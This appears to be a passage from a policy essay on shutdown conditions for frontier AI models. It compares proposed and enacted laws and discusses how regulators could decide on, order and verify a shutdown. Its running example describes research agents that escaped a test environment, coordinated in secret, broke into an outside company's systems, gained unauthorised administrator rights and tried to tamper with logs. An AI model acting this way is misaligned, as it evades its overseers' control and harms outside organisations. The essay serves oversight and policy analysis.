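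The amounts in these clauses differ by a factor of ten. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, American bills generally define catastrophic risk as more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. The AI Kill Switch Act's harm clause sets a much lower threshold, but it is the only one of these clauses that requires the harm to have already happened. SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties" with a number, so a developer that copied the phrase into a shutdown condition would have had to choose one.

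A condition that requires actual damage may well stop a model earlier than one that requires predicted damage, if its threshold is lower. If a model caused $100 million in damage and then much more, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary order a stop after the first $100 million. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could in principle ask for a stop sooner, but it would have to show that a loss of more than $1 billion was imminent, and the first $100 million in damage might be the only convincing evidence of that. Such a loss is especially hard to predict when the model's behaviour has just surprised its developer.

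The texts also differ on what counts as causing harm. SB 1047 covered harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", which would include harm from a weapon that a terrorist built with its help. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The AI Kill Switch Act's harm clause concerns the conduct of the AI system itself, so it probably would not cover harm done by a person who merely took a model's advice. Anthropic's three sources cover a cyberattack but leave out plain error, as well as chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which SB 1047 included. If a model that ran part of an electricity grid made a mistake and 60 people died, the AI Kill Switch Act's harm clause would apply, but Anthropic's draft apparently would not.

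Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which the company published in June and later turned into the draft, allows the list of risks to change as people learn more about what frontier models can do. The narrow list also suits Anthropic, which would be subject to the law it drafted.

Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, SB 1047 also listed theft of a model's weights as a safety incident. The Act's definition of a covered incident includes access to the weights only when the AI system itself gains it without permission, so it would not cover theft by a foreign intelligence service.

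Legislators also have not settled whether an incident must cause harm to count, or whether deception by a model counts. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft Great American AI Act, another federal proposal, with the state laws already in force. Unlike the state definitions, the draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" does not require actual harm, but it leaves out cases where a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring.

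### Testing the texts on the July incident

Under SB 1047, the break-in would probably have been a safety incident. The agents did things no user had asked for, and OpenAI's controls failed badly. Agents that can break into a working company's systems are fairly good evidence of a "demonstrably" increased risk of a critical harm, though this could be disputed. The bill's duties began before training, so they would have covered an unreleased research model if it was large enough. OpenAI would have had to report the incident to the attorney general, but it would have had to shut the model down only if its own protocol made such an event a shutdown condition.

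The AI Kill Switch Act is harder to apply, mainly because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its faults. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since testers deliberately try to make models resist shutdown or conceal what they are doing, and developers would have a reason to test less if every success counted as a covered incident.

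But the July agents left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's production systems. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the whole run was "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The May escapes would be easier to bring under the bill because they happened in training runs, which are not obviously tests.

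Another problem is that the loss-of-control clause applies only if the AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. OpenAI's technical report describes the break-in as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. OpenAI intended the models to solve the test, but not by that method. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, which would help the government's case. The bill's examples also include altering safety restrictions without permission, so a court might accept that unintended means are enough. A clause about unauthorised actions would have avoided this question. The attempts to tamper with logs might also count as concealment, provided that the logs belonged to a "monitoring mechanism" and not just to the scoring of the test.

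The bill may not cover the research model. It applies to a company that offers an AI system to others and earns enough from it. OpenAI does both with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only a small number of its own staff used the research model.

Anthropic's draft would cover this type of event as both a cyberattack and an escape from the developer's controls, but the amount of harm is an obstacle to applying it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note from November, reports that none of the incidents disclosed by leading AI companies had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The draft covers future risk, so the government could have argued from what the agents might do next. But the agents were looking for the answers to a test, and a judge would probably have wanted more evidence than that before finding an imminent threat to more than 50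 people.

The California proposal seems to fit best, because it requires only a serious risk of losing human control and sets no numerical threshold. Hundreds of agents working together for days without their developer's knowledge is a reasonable example of that risk. But CalMatters reports that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system. OpenAI acted once it understood what had happened, so the state would have had nothing to order.

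None of these texts would have interrupted the attack, since nobody at OpenAI knew about it until it was over. The only realistic chance to prevent it came earlier, with the alarm in June and the discovery in early July. By then the agents had harmed no outside company on any scale, and it would have been difficult to call a catastrophe imminent. A condition based on the failure of safeguards could have applied. The closest clause in the federal bill covers a model that subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, but it would not cover a safeguard that simply broke.

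### Rewriting a vague condition

Suppose a developer's protocol says, "We will shut the model down if it poses unacceptable risk." This doesn't specify an event, threshold, evidence, decision-maker, deadline or restart terms, or what "shut down" covers, so an outsider could never show that the developer had broken it. SB 1047 required protocols to state compliance requirements objectively enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them, and this sentence would presumably have failed. But the bill's own central test was "unreasonable risk", so a developer might have felt entitled to write something similar.

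Here is a version aimed at one danger, an agent that breaks out of the place where it is supposed to work:

> The developer will fully shut down the model if an agent running on it gains administrator rights that the written plan for its job does not allow, or signs in to another organisation's system with credentials that nobody gave it for that job. A log entry or a written notice from the system's owner is enough evidence. The duty officer decides, and the condition is met unless the officer can show within four hours that the report is false. Within one more hour, the developer will stop all training and inference of the model and of every derivative it controls, at every location on the attached list, and will preserve the weights and logs. The model may run again, one type of job at a time, after an outside reviewer has confirmed in writing how the agent gained access and has repeated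 the job without a second breach.

The hours are examples, and a duty officer may be the wrong person to decide. But an outsider with the job plan, the logs and the list of locations could check each part of the condition. Restarting by type of job follows what OpenAI did after July, when it allowed models back separately for each kind of work, with restrictions on their environment and network access.

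Under this wording, OpenAI would have had to shut down the research model by 5 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The 27 June alarm would probably have been enough to require a shutdown, since responders had already traced it to the test and could hardly have shown it to be false. A complete shutdown at that point would quite likely have prevented the attack. However, OpenAI found a version still running on 29 July, so there is some doubt that the shutdown would have been complete.

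### What precision costs

The same wording would also have required a full shutdown on 13 May, if anyone had noticed that an agent in a training run, looking for a protein data file, had used a Hugging Face access token that somebody had left exposed on the internet. In hindsight this was a good warning, but at the time most engineers would have thought it absurd to shut a model down completely over it. A company that had to do so several times a year would soon rewrite its condition. The governor's announcement in Random Lengths News mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If every developer had adopted this wording, each of those incidents might have led to a full shutdown.

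A drafter could raise the threshold, for example by requiring two breaches within a month or some damage to the other organisation's system. Each change would prevent some false alarms but also shorten the warning time. In the July case, waiting for damage to an outside system would have left almost no warning time.

Precise wording also leaves gaps. When the agents began writing notes to one another in May, they used credentials that OpenAI had given them and did not exploit any weakness in the software. Hundreds of agents later coordinated through these notes, but the rewritten condition does not cover them. The phrase "unacceptable risk" could have covered them if someone at OpenAI had chosen to read it that way.

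Some gaps would be deliberate. A developer could write job plans so broad that they covered almost anything an agent did, or keep fewer logs. An outside reviewer would therefore have to examine the plans as well as the breaches. The paperwork would also be considerable. OpenAI's research environment gave different jobs different access to the internet and to tools, so each type of job would need its own list, which would go out of date whenever engineers changed the system.

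A developer could keep the precise condition and add a general one for unforeseen events, much as SB 1047 ended its list of critical harms with others "of comparable severity". To give the general condition more force, the protocol could require the duty officer to record within a day why a serious alarm did or did not meet it. An outsider could check when the officer wrote the record and compare it with the logs, but could not settle whether the judgement was right. Under this rule, the staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June would have had to write down why they were letting the run continue.

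## Who decides that a condition has been met

The condition drafted above for a breakout leaves the decision to a duty officer, who works for the developer. The condition is therefore self-judged, meaning that the developer alone decides whether the event has happened. SB 1047 would have allowed this, and Perez found that laws already in force often leave the regulated company to judge whether it has reached the threshold for stopping.

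The developer chooses the tests, runs them, interprets the results, and loses money if it shuts the model down. This conflict of interest can bias its choices even if it doesn't cheat. The model that completed 43 of 100 hacking tasks, just under its developer's limit of half, could complete as many as 68 if the testers allowed two tries at each task instead of one. Both are reasonable ways to run the test, but a company that depends on the model for income will be more inclined to allow only one try.

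Money isn't the only difficulty. There is no sign that revenue influenced the OpenAI staff who let the run continue after the alarm of 27 June. They saw an odd event during a hacking test, where odd events are normal. An outsider might have made the same mistake, but would not have been responsible for getting the test finished.

The evidence may also come from the model itself. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic warns that once AI automates research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to obscure the evidence. To address this, the company holds such analyses to very high standards of evidence. Perez calls this a poor response, which seems right, because a strict standard doesn't help if the model has tampered with the records that staff are checking.

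No one can stop a model faster than its developer, and no outsider knows it as well, so it would be foolish to take the decision away from the developer altogether. The practical question is who else should be able to decide that a condition has been met, and what evidence they would need first.

### What outsiders can add

Outside evaluators can repeat the developer's tests or run their own. They need enough computing time and access to the model without its usual safeguards to check a condition based on a test score. If the condition is based on a breach, they need the job plans, the logs and the alarms, preferably as the alarms go off. The METR and Redwood researchers arrived after the Hugging Face incident and looked only at the week of the attack, so they could not judge whether the June alarm should have ended the run.

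Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a more permanent arrangement, in which evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic has committed to this and OpenAI has followed, but Perez points out that it rests on contracts, not law. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), the governor's September order sought recommendations on requiring on-site evaluators and on having an independent body repeatedly check that a kill switch works.

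Whoever pays the evaluators has some influence over them. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. A company couldn't pay a bonus for favorable results, but it could still decline to renew the contract of an evaluator who reported unfavorable ones. California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning the evaluators itself.

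Government examiners don't depend on the company for business, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, would start with them. Its blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, uses the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest American banks as its model. But government examiners answer to politicians. In June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, White House officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing unit to stop publishing its assessments. The unit kept testing, but outsiders could no longer see whether officials acted on its findings.

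Employees notice things that no evaluator thought to ask about. They already have access, but they need protection and somebody to tell. California and Connecticut prohibit frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their directors on it every quarter. An engineer who maintained OpenAI's package store and saw the agents' notes there in May might not count as responsible for safety. California's experts want to extend the protection to contractors and former employees, but that might not help such an engineer.

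Customers such as banks and hospitals often see a failure before the developer does. An airline that notices a fault before the manufacturer does has its own engineers and flight data, and can rely on an independent investigator. A company that rents an AI model can't inspect it and can stop only its own use of it. Perez proposes that credible evidence from a customer should require the authorities to open an evaluation and give a decision, with reasons, within a fixed time.

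If developers send incident reports to one public office, the office can compare events across companies. An event that looks like a fluke to one developer may be the third of its kind across the industry that month. But the office also needs the underlying records and staff who can interpret them. If it has only the developer's own account, it is still relying on the developer's judgement.

### The law in force

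Seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey have binding stop requirements: the EU AI Act, two Korean statutes, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU Act, the older Korean statute and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The California act concerns labelling. If a customer alters a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

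The EU AI Act divides the decision among several parties. For high-risk systems, Article 14 gives the stop function to a person whom the customer assigns. Article 26 requires the customer to suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think that using the system according to the provider's instructions may present a risk. The customer has no independent means of finding such risks, so it will often have to rely on what the provider says. National authorities can require a company to withdraw or recall a risky system within 15 working days at most. Companies don't yet have to comply with Articles 14 and 26, because an amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

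General-purpose models come under a different provision, Article 93(1)(c), which lets the European Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Despite the word "request", if a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez found no other binding provision for stopping a general-purpose model itself. But the power concerns a model's presence on the market, so it would probably not have applied to the unreleased research model behind the July attack.

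The Commission also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory commits to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model if the model's systemic risks are not acceptable. This is probably the closest European law comes to a shutdown condition for frontier models, but the signatory itself decides what is acceptable. A panel of independent experts can send the Commission an alert about a model, but it can't compel the company to give it access or the Commission to act.

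In Korea, a government official decides whether the condition has been met. Under the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown when it is necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies." The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the Act only lets the science minister recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company could receive a request it cannot carry out. Because any agency can make the request, no agency has a particular duty to prepare for one. Under Korea's newer AI statute, the minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation only after an investigation, and a company that disobeys the order faces a fine.

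Under Article 12 of Vietnam's law, the authorities can require suspension, recall or reassessment after a serious incident, without waiting for the company to fail in its own duty to act. They can also act on a risk of serious harm before any incident, but only for systems that were already running when the law took effect. That additional power ends in March 2027 for most systems and in September 2027 for those in health care, education and finance.

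Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service if it refuses to correct a violation, or immediately if the circumstances are serious. Under the rules on human-like services, the company itself must limit or stop the service when it discovers a major security threat. Fines under those rules are at most 200,000 yuan, a small sum for a large developer.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents but give nobody the power to stop a model. A developer has 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both states can fine a developer that fails to report. The California Governor's Office (2025) notes that members of the public can also report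 potential incidents. Neither statute specifies what the office receiving a report should do with it. An official who learned that a model was evading its developer's monitoring could ask the company to stop the model.

Many incidents would never reach that official. CalMatters describes SB 53's bar for reporting as high, and the legislature seems to have raised it before passing the bill. The July 2025 version covered a loss of control that damaged property, but the enacted law covers one only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody died or was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, so it would probably have been reportable, if at all, under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers.

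An earlier version of SB 53 would at least have made developers disclose whether they could carry out a full shutdown. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that Wiener had agreed to this amendment. A developer could have answered no without breaking the law. The amendment seems to have been dropped before Newsom signed the bill. Perez lists no provision on halting in the enacted text, and the summary in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI legislation, covers frameworks, risk assessments and reports but not shutdown. This isn't conclusive, because a summary could leave out such a small duty.

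Perez also looked for evidence that missing powers matter in practice. Of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, 972 ended without anybody stopping the system. In 632 of these, a stop was possible but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126) was missing. These figures warrant some caution because two language models did most of the classifying, and they were instructed to count deepfakes spread on platforms automatically as a legal gap. Among autonomous systems, technology was what was missing in 30 of 35 cases, and most of those involved vehicles and robots. The study supports giving officials more power over AI in general, but it is weak evidence about frontier models.

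### How the American proposals would work

The proposals for a shutdown order differ most in whether the model keeps running during a dispute and who has to go to court.

| Proposal | Who makes the finding | Does the model run during the dispute? | Who has to go to court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | No | The developer |
| California experts' report | State officials | No, unless a court grants an injunction | The developer |
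| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Yes, until the judge rules | The government |
| ARI's blueprint | A senior federal official | No, but the order soon lapses without a court case | The government |

The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order under the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the company 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in effect during that time. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to decide.

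The bill sets fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations, such as failing to report an incident. The Secretary must hold a hearing before imposing either fine. The smallest company the bill covers, with $500 million a year in revenue from its AI, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would soon ruin it. A company with $30 billion a year in revenue would take in about $82 million a day and could, in principle, pay the fine and keep defying the order. The Secretary's remaining option would be to have the Attorney General take the company to court.

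The California experts' order would also take effect immediately. UA.News reports that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and that the state's emergency services office would investigate after every order. Licensed evaluators would give regulators their findings unredacted, so officials wouldn't depend on the company's account. If the legislature limited the power to companies that refuse to contain their systems, companies would again be partly judging themselves, because a company that believes it has the problem under control hasn't refused anything. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority."

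According to The News International, Anthropic's draft would require an evaluator who identifies an imminent threat to inform the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The model would keep running during this process unless the company stopped it voluntarily.

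ARI would let a senior official stop a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in effect while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order. ARI expects such orders to be rare because it would also require every developer's published safety framework to contain the conditions for stopping development or deployment. If the developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to halt until they resolved the disagreement.

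Three further proposals were before Congress or in circulation at the start of December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how the regulator would learn of a danger and who would have to prove it:

- Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, though its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan's earlier outline, which thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* quotes, called for accredited private organisations to work inside the companies and call in federal and state enforcers.
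- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The developer would have to persuade the regulator first, so doubt would count against release. Approval before release doesn't by itself settle when a running model must stop.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, which would give officials first-hand evidence. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

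### Speed and misuse

The argument for letting an official act at once is that some harm is irreversible and a court takes time. An agent that is breaking into one company after another could break into more before a court holds a hearing. Judges can rule within hours in an emergency, but a judge who has never seen a model's logs would need someone to explain them first.

In the July incident, though, even an official with the power to stop the model instantly would have learned of the attack too late to stop it. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July, a week after it had ended and 23 days after the first alarm. If the incident counted under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would have had until 4 August to report it, and by then it had already shut down the last version of the research model. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, and the 48-hour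 deadline that California's experts recommend would have fallen on 22 July. The need for speed is therefore at least as strong a reason to let evaluators see the alarms when the developer does as it is to let an official decide instead of a court.

The argument for safeguards is that an official may be wrong, or may use the power to punish a company or favour its rivals. A mistaken order would cut off every customer at once, including hospitals. Recent American experience gives some reason for concern. ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not released its framework for AI models, so it was unclear which models the framework covers. The Hindustan Times reports that in April the White House asked the new head of the Commerce Department's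 testing unit, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days after starting. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

Refusing to create a shutdown power wouldn't remove this danger, since the export-control directive of June took two of Anthropic's models out of service without such a power. A statute that named the grounds for a shutdown, required evidence and provided for a prompt hearing could make abuse by officials harder than it is now, particularly if it also blocked other ways of forcing a shutdown, as Anthropic's draft tries to do.

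ARI's arrangement seems the best of the four. The model stops at once, but the government has to start justifying the shutdown within three days. If officials made a mistake and dropped the matter, customers would lose the model for 72 hours. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the same mistake could keep the model offline for months while the company waited for the appeals court. However, the developer holds most of the evidence, so a 72-hour limit might force officials to go to court before they understood what had happened. Conditions written in advance would make the hearing easier. A judge can determine fairly quickly whether an agent signed in with credentials that nobody gave it, but would struggle to decide whether humans have lost control.

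### Who may restart the model

None of the instruments in Perez's survey, including the EU AI Act, specifies who may authorise a restart or on what evidence. The effect of this gap depends on who ordered the stop. A developer that acted on its own condition can restart the model whenever it likes. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act has no end date, so the model would stay off until the Secretary lifted it or a court intervened, even if the developer had already fixed the fault.

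California's experts would require officials to lift an order once the imminent danger had passed. Read literally, that test would be met as soon as the order worked, because a model that nobody is running poses no imminent danger. The test should instead be whether the model would be dangerous if somebody switched it on again. ARI's time limits raise a similar problem, because an order could lapse before the fault was fixed if the court was slow.

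Drafters probably leave out restarting partly because they are thinking about the emergency and not the week after it. Another likely reason is that much of the European law borrows from product regulation, which lets a recalled product return once it meets the standard, but no agreed standard exists for a model that has broken out of its test environment. Officials may also not want the job of approving restarts, because whoever approves one will be blamed for the next incident, while keeping a model off mostly upsets its customers and developer. A regulator with sole control over restarting would probably be slow, and developers who expected that would resist the shutdown order harder.

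Perez recommends that every order state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they have been met, and that it expire after a short period unless the authorities renew it on fresh evidence. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June ended in roughly this way, though no statute required it. The company built a filter against the known bypass, the government checked the filter, and access returned in stages.

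The evidence needed to restart a model depends on why it was stopped. If it crossed a capability threshold, a restart requires stronger safeguards, because waiting won't make the model less capable. If staff lost the ability to monitor it, engineers can show that the monitoring works again. Safety is harder to show after a breakout, because a model that behaves well when somebody repeats the job may have recognised the test. Closing the hole it used is firmer evidence, but not enough. OpenAI had closed the gaps it knew about when it resumed testing in July, and the agents still found another route. An outside reviewer might have missed that route too, but could have insisted on restarting one job at a time, with somebody watching.

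## How a government could verify a shutdown

OpenAI shut down the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in on 25 July 2026, but it missed a version that staff found still running four days later. The company disclosed this itself, so it looks like an oversight rather than deceit. When a developer says it has shut down a model, a government has to allow for both honest mistakes and deceit.

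The claim that a developer has carried out a full shutdown has several parts:

- no training run is using the model or a derivative;
- no copy is producing output, either for the public or for the developer's own staff;
- the cloud companies and customers that hold copies have stopped them too;
- nothing has started again since.

An inspector can confirm that a particular server is idle, but confirming that no server anywhere is running the model is much harder. A single visit also can't show that the model will stay shut down, because someone could restart it the day after the inspector leaves.

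*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Verifiers check that the computing a developer declared was what the developer said it was, and separately check that there is no undeclared computing. The report is about states that distrust each other, but the division suits a regulator and a company just as well. A domestic regulator also has legal tools that a foreign inspector lacks, such as subpoenas and search warrants.

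### Evidence about the known copies

The developer of the wholesaler's model runs a public service, overnight research jobs and a training run, and uses two cloud companies. An inspector would probably start with a register of every copy of the weights, showing where each file is, who can read it and what it is for. Software can compute a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash, which lets the inspector confirm that the file on a disk is the one in the register. A fine-tuned version has different weights and therefore a different hash, so it needs its own entry.

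The register's weakness is that the developer writes it. The register will omit any copy of the model that an engineer made for an experiment and then forgot. A register that the developer files with the regulator every month is more reliable than one it writes after receiving a shutdown order, because the developer has less reason to leave copies out before anything has gone wrong.

Logs are better evidence that training and research jobs have ended. The scheduler, the program that assigns work to processors, records when each job starts and stops, and the storage system records who opens the weights file. If the last job using the weights ended at 14:05 and nobody has opened the file since, the model has almost certainly stopped on the machines those logs cover. But an administrator can alter logs, and so can a model that has gained an administrator's rights, as the July agents did over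 OpenAI's package store. The regulator could require the system to send each entry to outside storage immediately, so that later tampering could affect only entries not yet sent.

The inspector can check whether the model is still available to the public by trying to use it, though this won't show whether the developer still uses it internally. The requests should come from ordinary accounts, in several places and at unannounced times, because a developer that knew which account was the inspector's could block only that one. Getting an answer doesn't prove that the model is still running, since the developer may have moved customers to an older one. To tell the two models apart, the inspector would need questions that they are known to answer differently.

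The cloud companies can confirm what happened on their own machines. The first only rents machines to the developer, so it may not know what ran on them, but it knows how many it rented out and for how long. The second runs the model itself and can say directly whether it has stopped. The developer is a large customer of both, so their word isn't fully independent. Their invoices are more useful, because the inspector can compare them with the developer's logs. Suppose the first company billed the developer for 40,000 processor-hours in the week after the shutdown, and the developer's logs explain 38,500. The other 1,500 hours would be enough to run one copy on 16 processors for almost four days. There may be an innocent explanation, but the inspector can now ask the developer about those hours.

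### Power, traffic and people

An idle data centre draws much less power than a busy one, so a government could verify a shutdown from the power meter if the developer had only one model. Usually, though, other models will be running in the same building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from power readings. In training, thousands of processors repeat the same step together, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a regular pattern. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs in data centres whose operators had declared only inference, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases, provided that the meter took at least two readings a second.

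Those operators did not try to hide their training. The best of eight concealment strategies hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a whole day. In small-scale training, the same strategy also required roughly two to four times the computing power to produce an equally good model. These results are promising for verifying that training has stopped, which is one part of a shutdown claim, but nobody has yet shown that the method works as well on a real building's power supply. The method would not show which model someone was training, and it was not designed to show that inference had stopped.

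Another approach is to monitor the data centre's link to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes gathering evidence there instead of at each chip, so verifiers have only one place to watch. This gives them raw evidence of how a cluster is being used, but someone must still work out whether that use was allowed. An overnight research job that kept its output inside the building would presumably leave little trace on the link.

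An inspector on site can count machines, open cabinets and look at the job queue on the operator's screen. Processors look the same whichever model they are running, so the visit mainly helps confirm that the logs cover every machine. Still, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more access of this kind can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

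Staff may know about a copy of the model that is missing from the records. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the most ready to use of their six approaches, because neither needs new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A developer that secretly kept selling access to a model would need engineers, salespeople and billing staff, and its customers would also know, but two or three researchers could keep a model running for their own experiments. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 ways to check limits on research, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and warns that some are not ready for use.

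An inspector should look for records kept by people who don't answer to the same manager. If the scheduler's log, the cloud company's invoice and the night-shift engineer's account all show that nothing ran after 14:05, faking the shutdown would have required several people to lie consistently. The developer could still be mistaken if nobody involved knew about a copy of the model that was still running.

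### The audit in the AI Kill Switch Act

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the weights and telemetry, notify users and confirm that it has complied, all "as soon as practicable". The Secretary of Homeland Security would then have to verify compliance by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review.

Listing preservation first makes sense, because a company that stopped a model by wiping its servers would also destroy the evidence. But the bill doesn't specify which telemetry the company must keep or for how long. Perez surveyed forty instruments and found that none fully specifies what people must preserve when they stop a system.

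The bill also does not specify what a confirmation must contain, so a one-sentence letter might be enough. A useful confirmation would list every copy of the weights, when each stopped running, and who checked. Because the list of methods uses the word "or", the department could rely on telemetry alone, which is a record produced by the company.

The duty to verify arises only when the company confirms the shutdown. This gap is limited, because a company that never confirmed would be violating the order, and the Secretary could issue subpoenas and open an investigation in any case. A more serious problem is that the bill requires only one audit and sets no deadline for it. If a model were restarted a week after a successful audit, the government would have to find out some other way.

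OpenAI's experience in July shows how a company could honestly give a false confirmation of a shutdown. Suppose the company had been under a shutdown order and had confirmed on 25 July that the model was off. An auditor who arrived the next day and checked every machine on the company's list would have found them all idle and approved the false confirmation. To find the version still running, the auditor would have had to look for machines that weren't on the list.

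The company might not have been in breach either. Under the bill, a minor violation or a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A forgotten copy could well qualify. The clause is reasonable for late paperwork, but it would be better if it excluded copies of a dangerous model that are still running.

The public might never learn whether the audit found that the model had stopped. The Secretary must tell Congress about the finding behind the order, the actions ordered and the company involved, but need not report the audit's result. Non-public information that the company submits would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

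The department would also need to know that nobody was loading the preserved weights. One way to prevent this would be to encrypt the weights and split the key between the company and the department, so that neither could decrypt them alone. For monitoring running models generally, Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep the weights inside one data centre with strong security and watch that data centre closely. After a shutdown, the department would have much less to monitor.

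### Rehearsing a shutdown

An audit would reveal too late that a company can't stop its model. California's experts propose a demonstration beforehand, according to CalMatters, and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan describes what it would involve. Developers would work with their cloud providers to prepare protocols for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would periodically test these procedures and check that models could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain the ability to shut a model down but doesn't require a drill, though the department could perhaps add one through its yearly rules.

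A drill is informative only if somebody records when the model stops at each location. For example, the wholesaler's developer might hold one at ten o'clock on a Sunday morning. Its public service stops at 10:02, the first cloud company's machines at 10:06 and the training run at 10:15. At the second cloud company, the engineer on duty doesn't recognise the order and rings back to check it, so the copies there run until 11:40. On Tuesday, somebody notices a research job that had restarted automatically. The full shutdown therefore took two days, though the developer would probably prefer to report the two minutes it took to stop the public service.

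Drills on a popular model cut off its customers. The developer could stop the model in one region only, but would not learn whether every region could stop together. It might be better to test the procedure when developers retire old models, which they have to switch off anyway. A regulator could attend, time each step, and return a month later to check whether any part of the model remained. An old model may have fewer users and simpler connections than a new one, so shutting down a new one would probably take somewhat longer.

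Testers could also measure how good a company is at finding copies of its own model. With management's consent, they could place 20 harmless, marked copies around the company's systems and ask staff to find them. If staff found 18, they would probably be missing some real copies too. With only 20 planted copies, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. Forgotten copies may also be harder to find than planted ones.

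Most drills would begin with an order to stop, so they would not test whether staff decide to stop when they see an alarm. That step failed at OpenAI in June, when staff saw an alarm and let the run continue. Perez describes a similar failure with an escalator at a station near Boston. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Testing the button would not have revealed that riders might fail to press it. Some drills should therefore begin with an ambiguous alarm, and testers should time how long staff take to decide what it means.

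### Whether agents stop when told to

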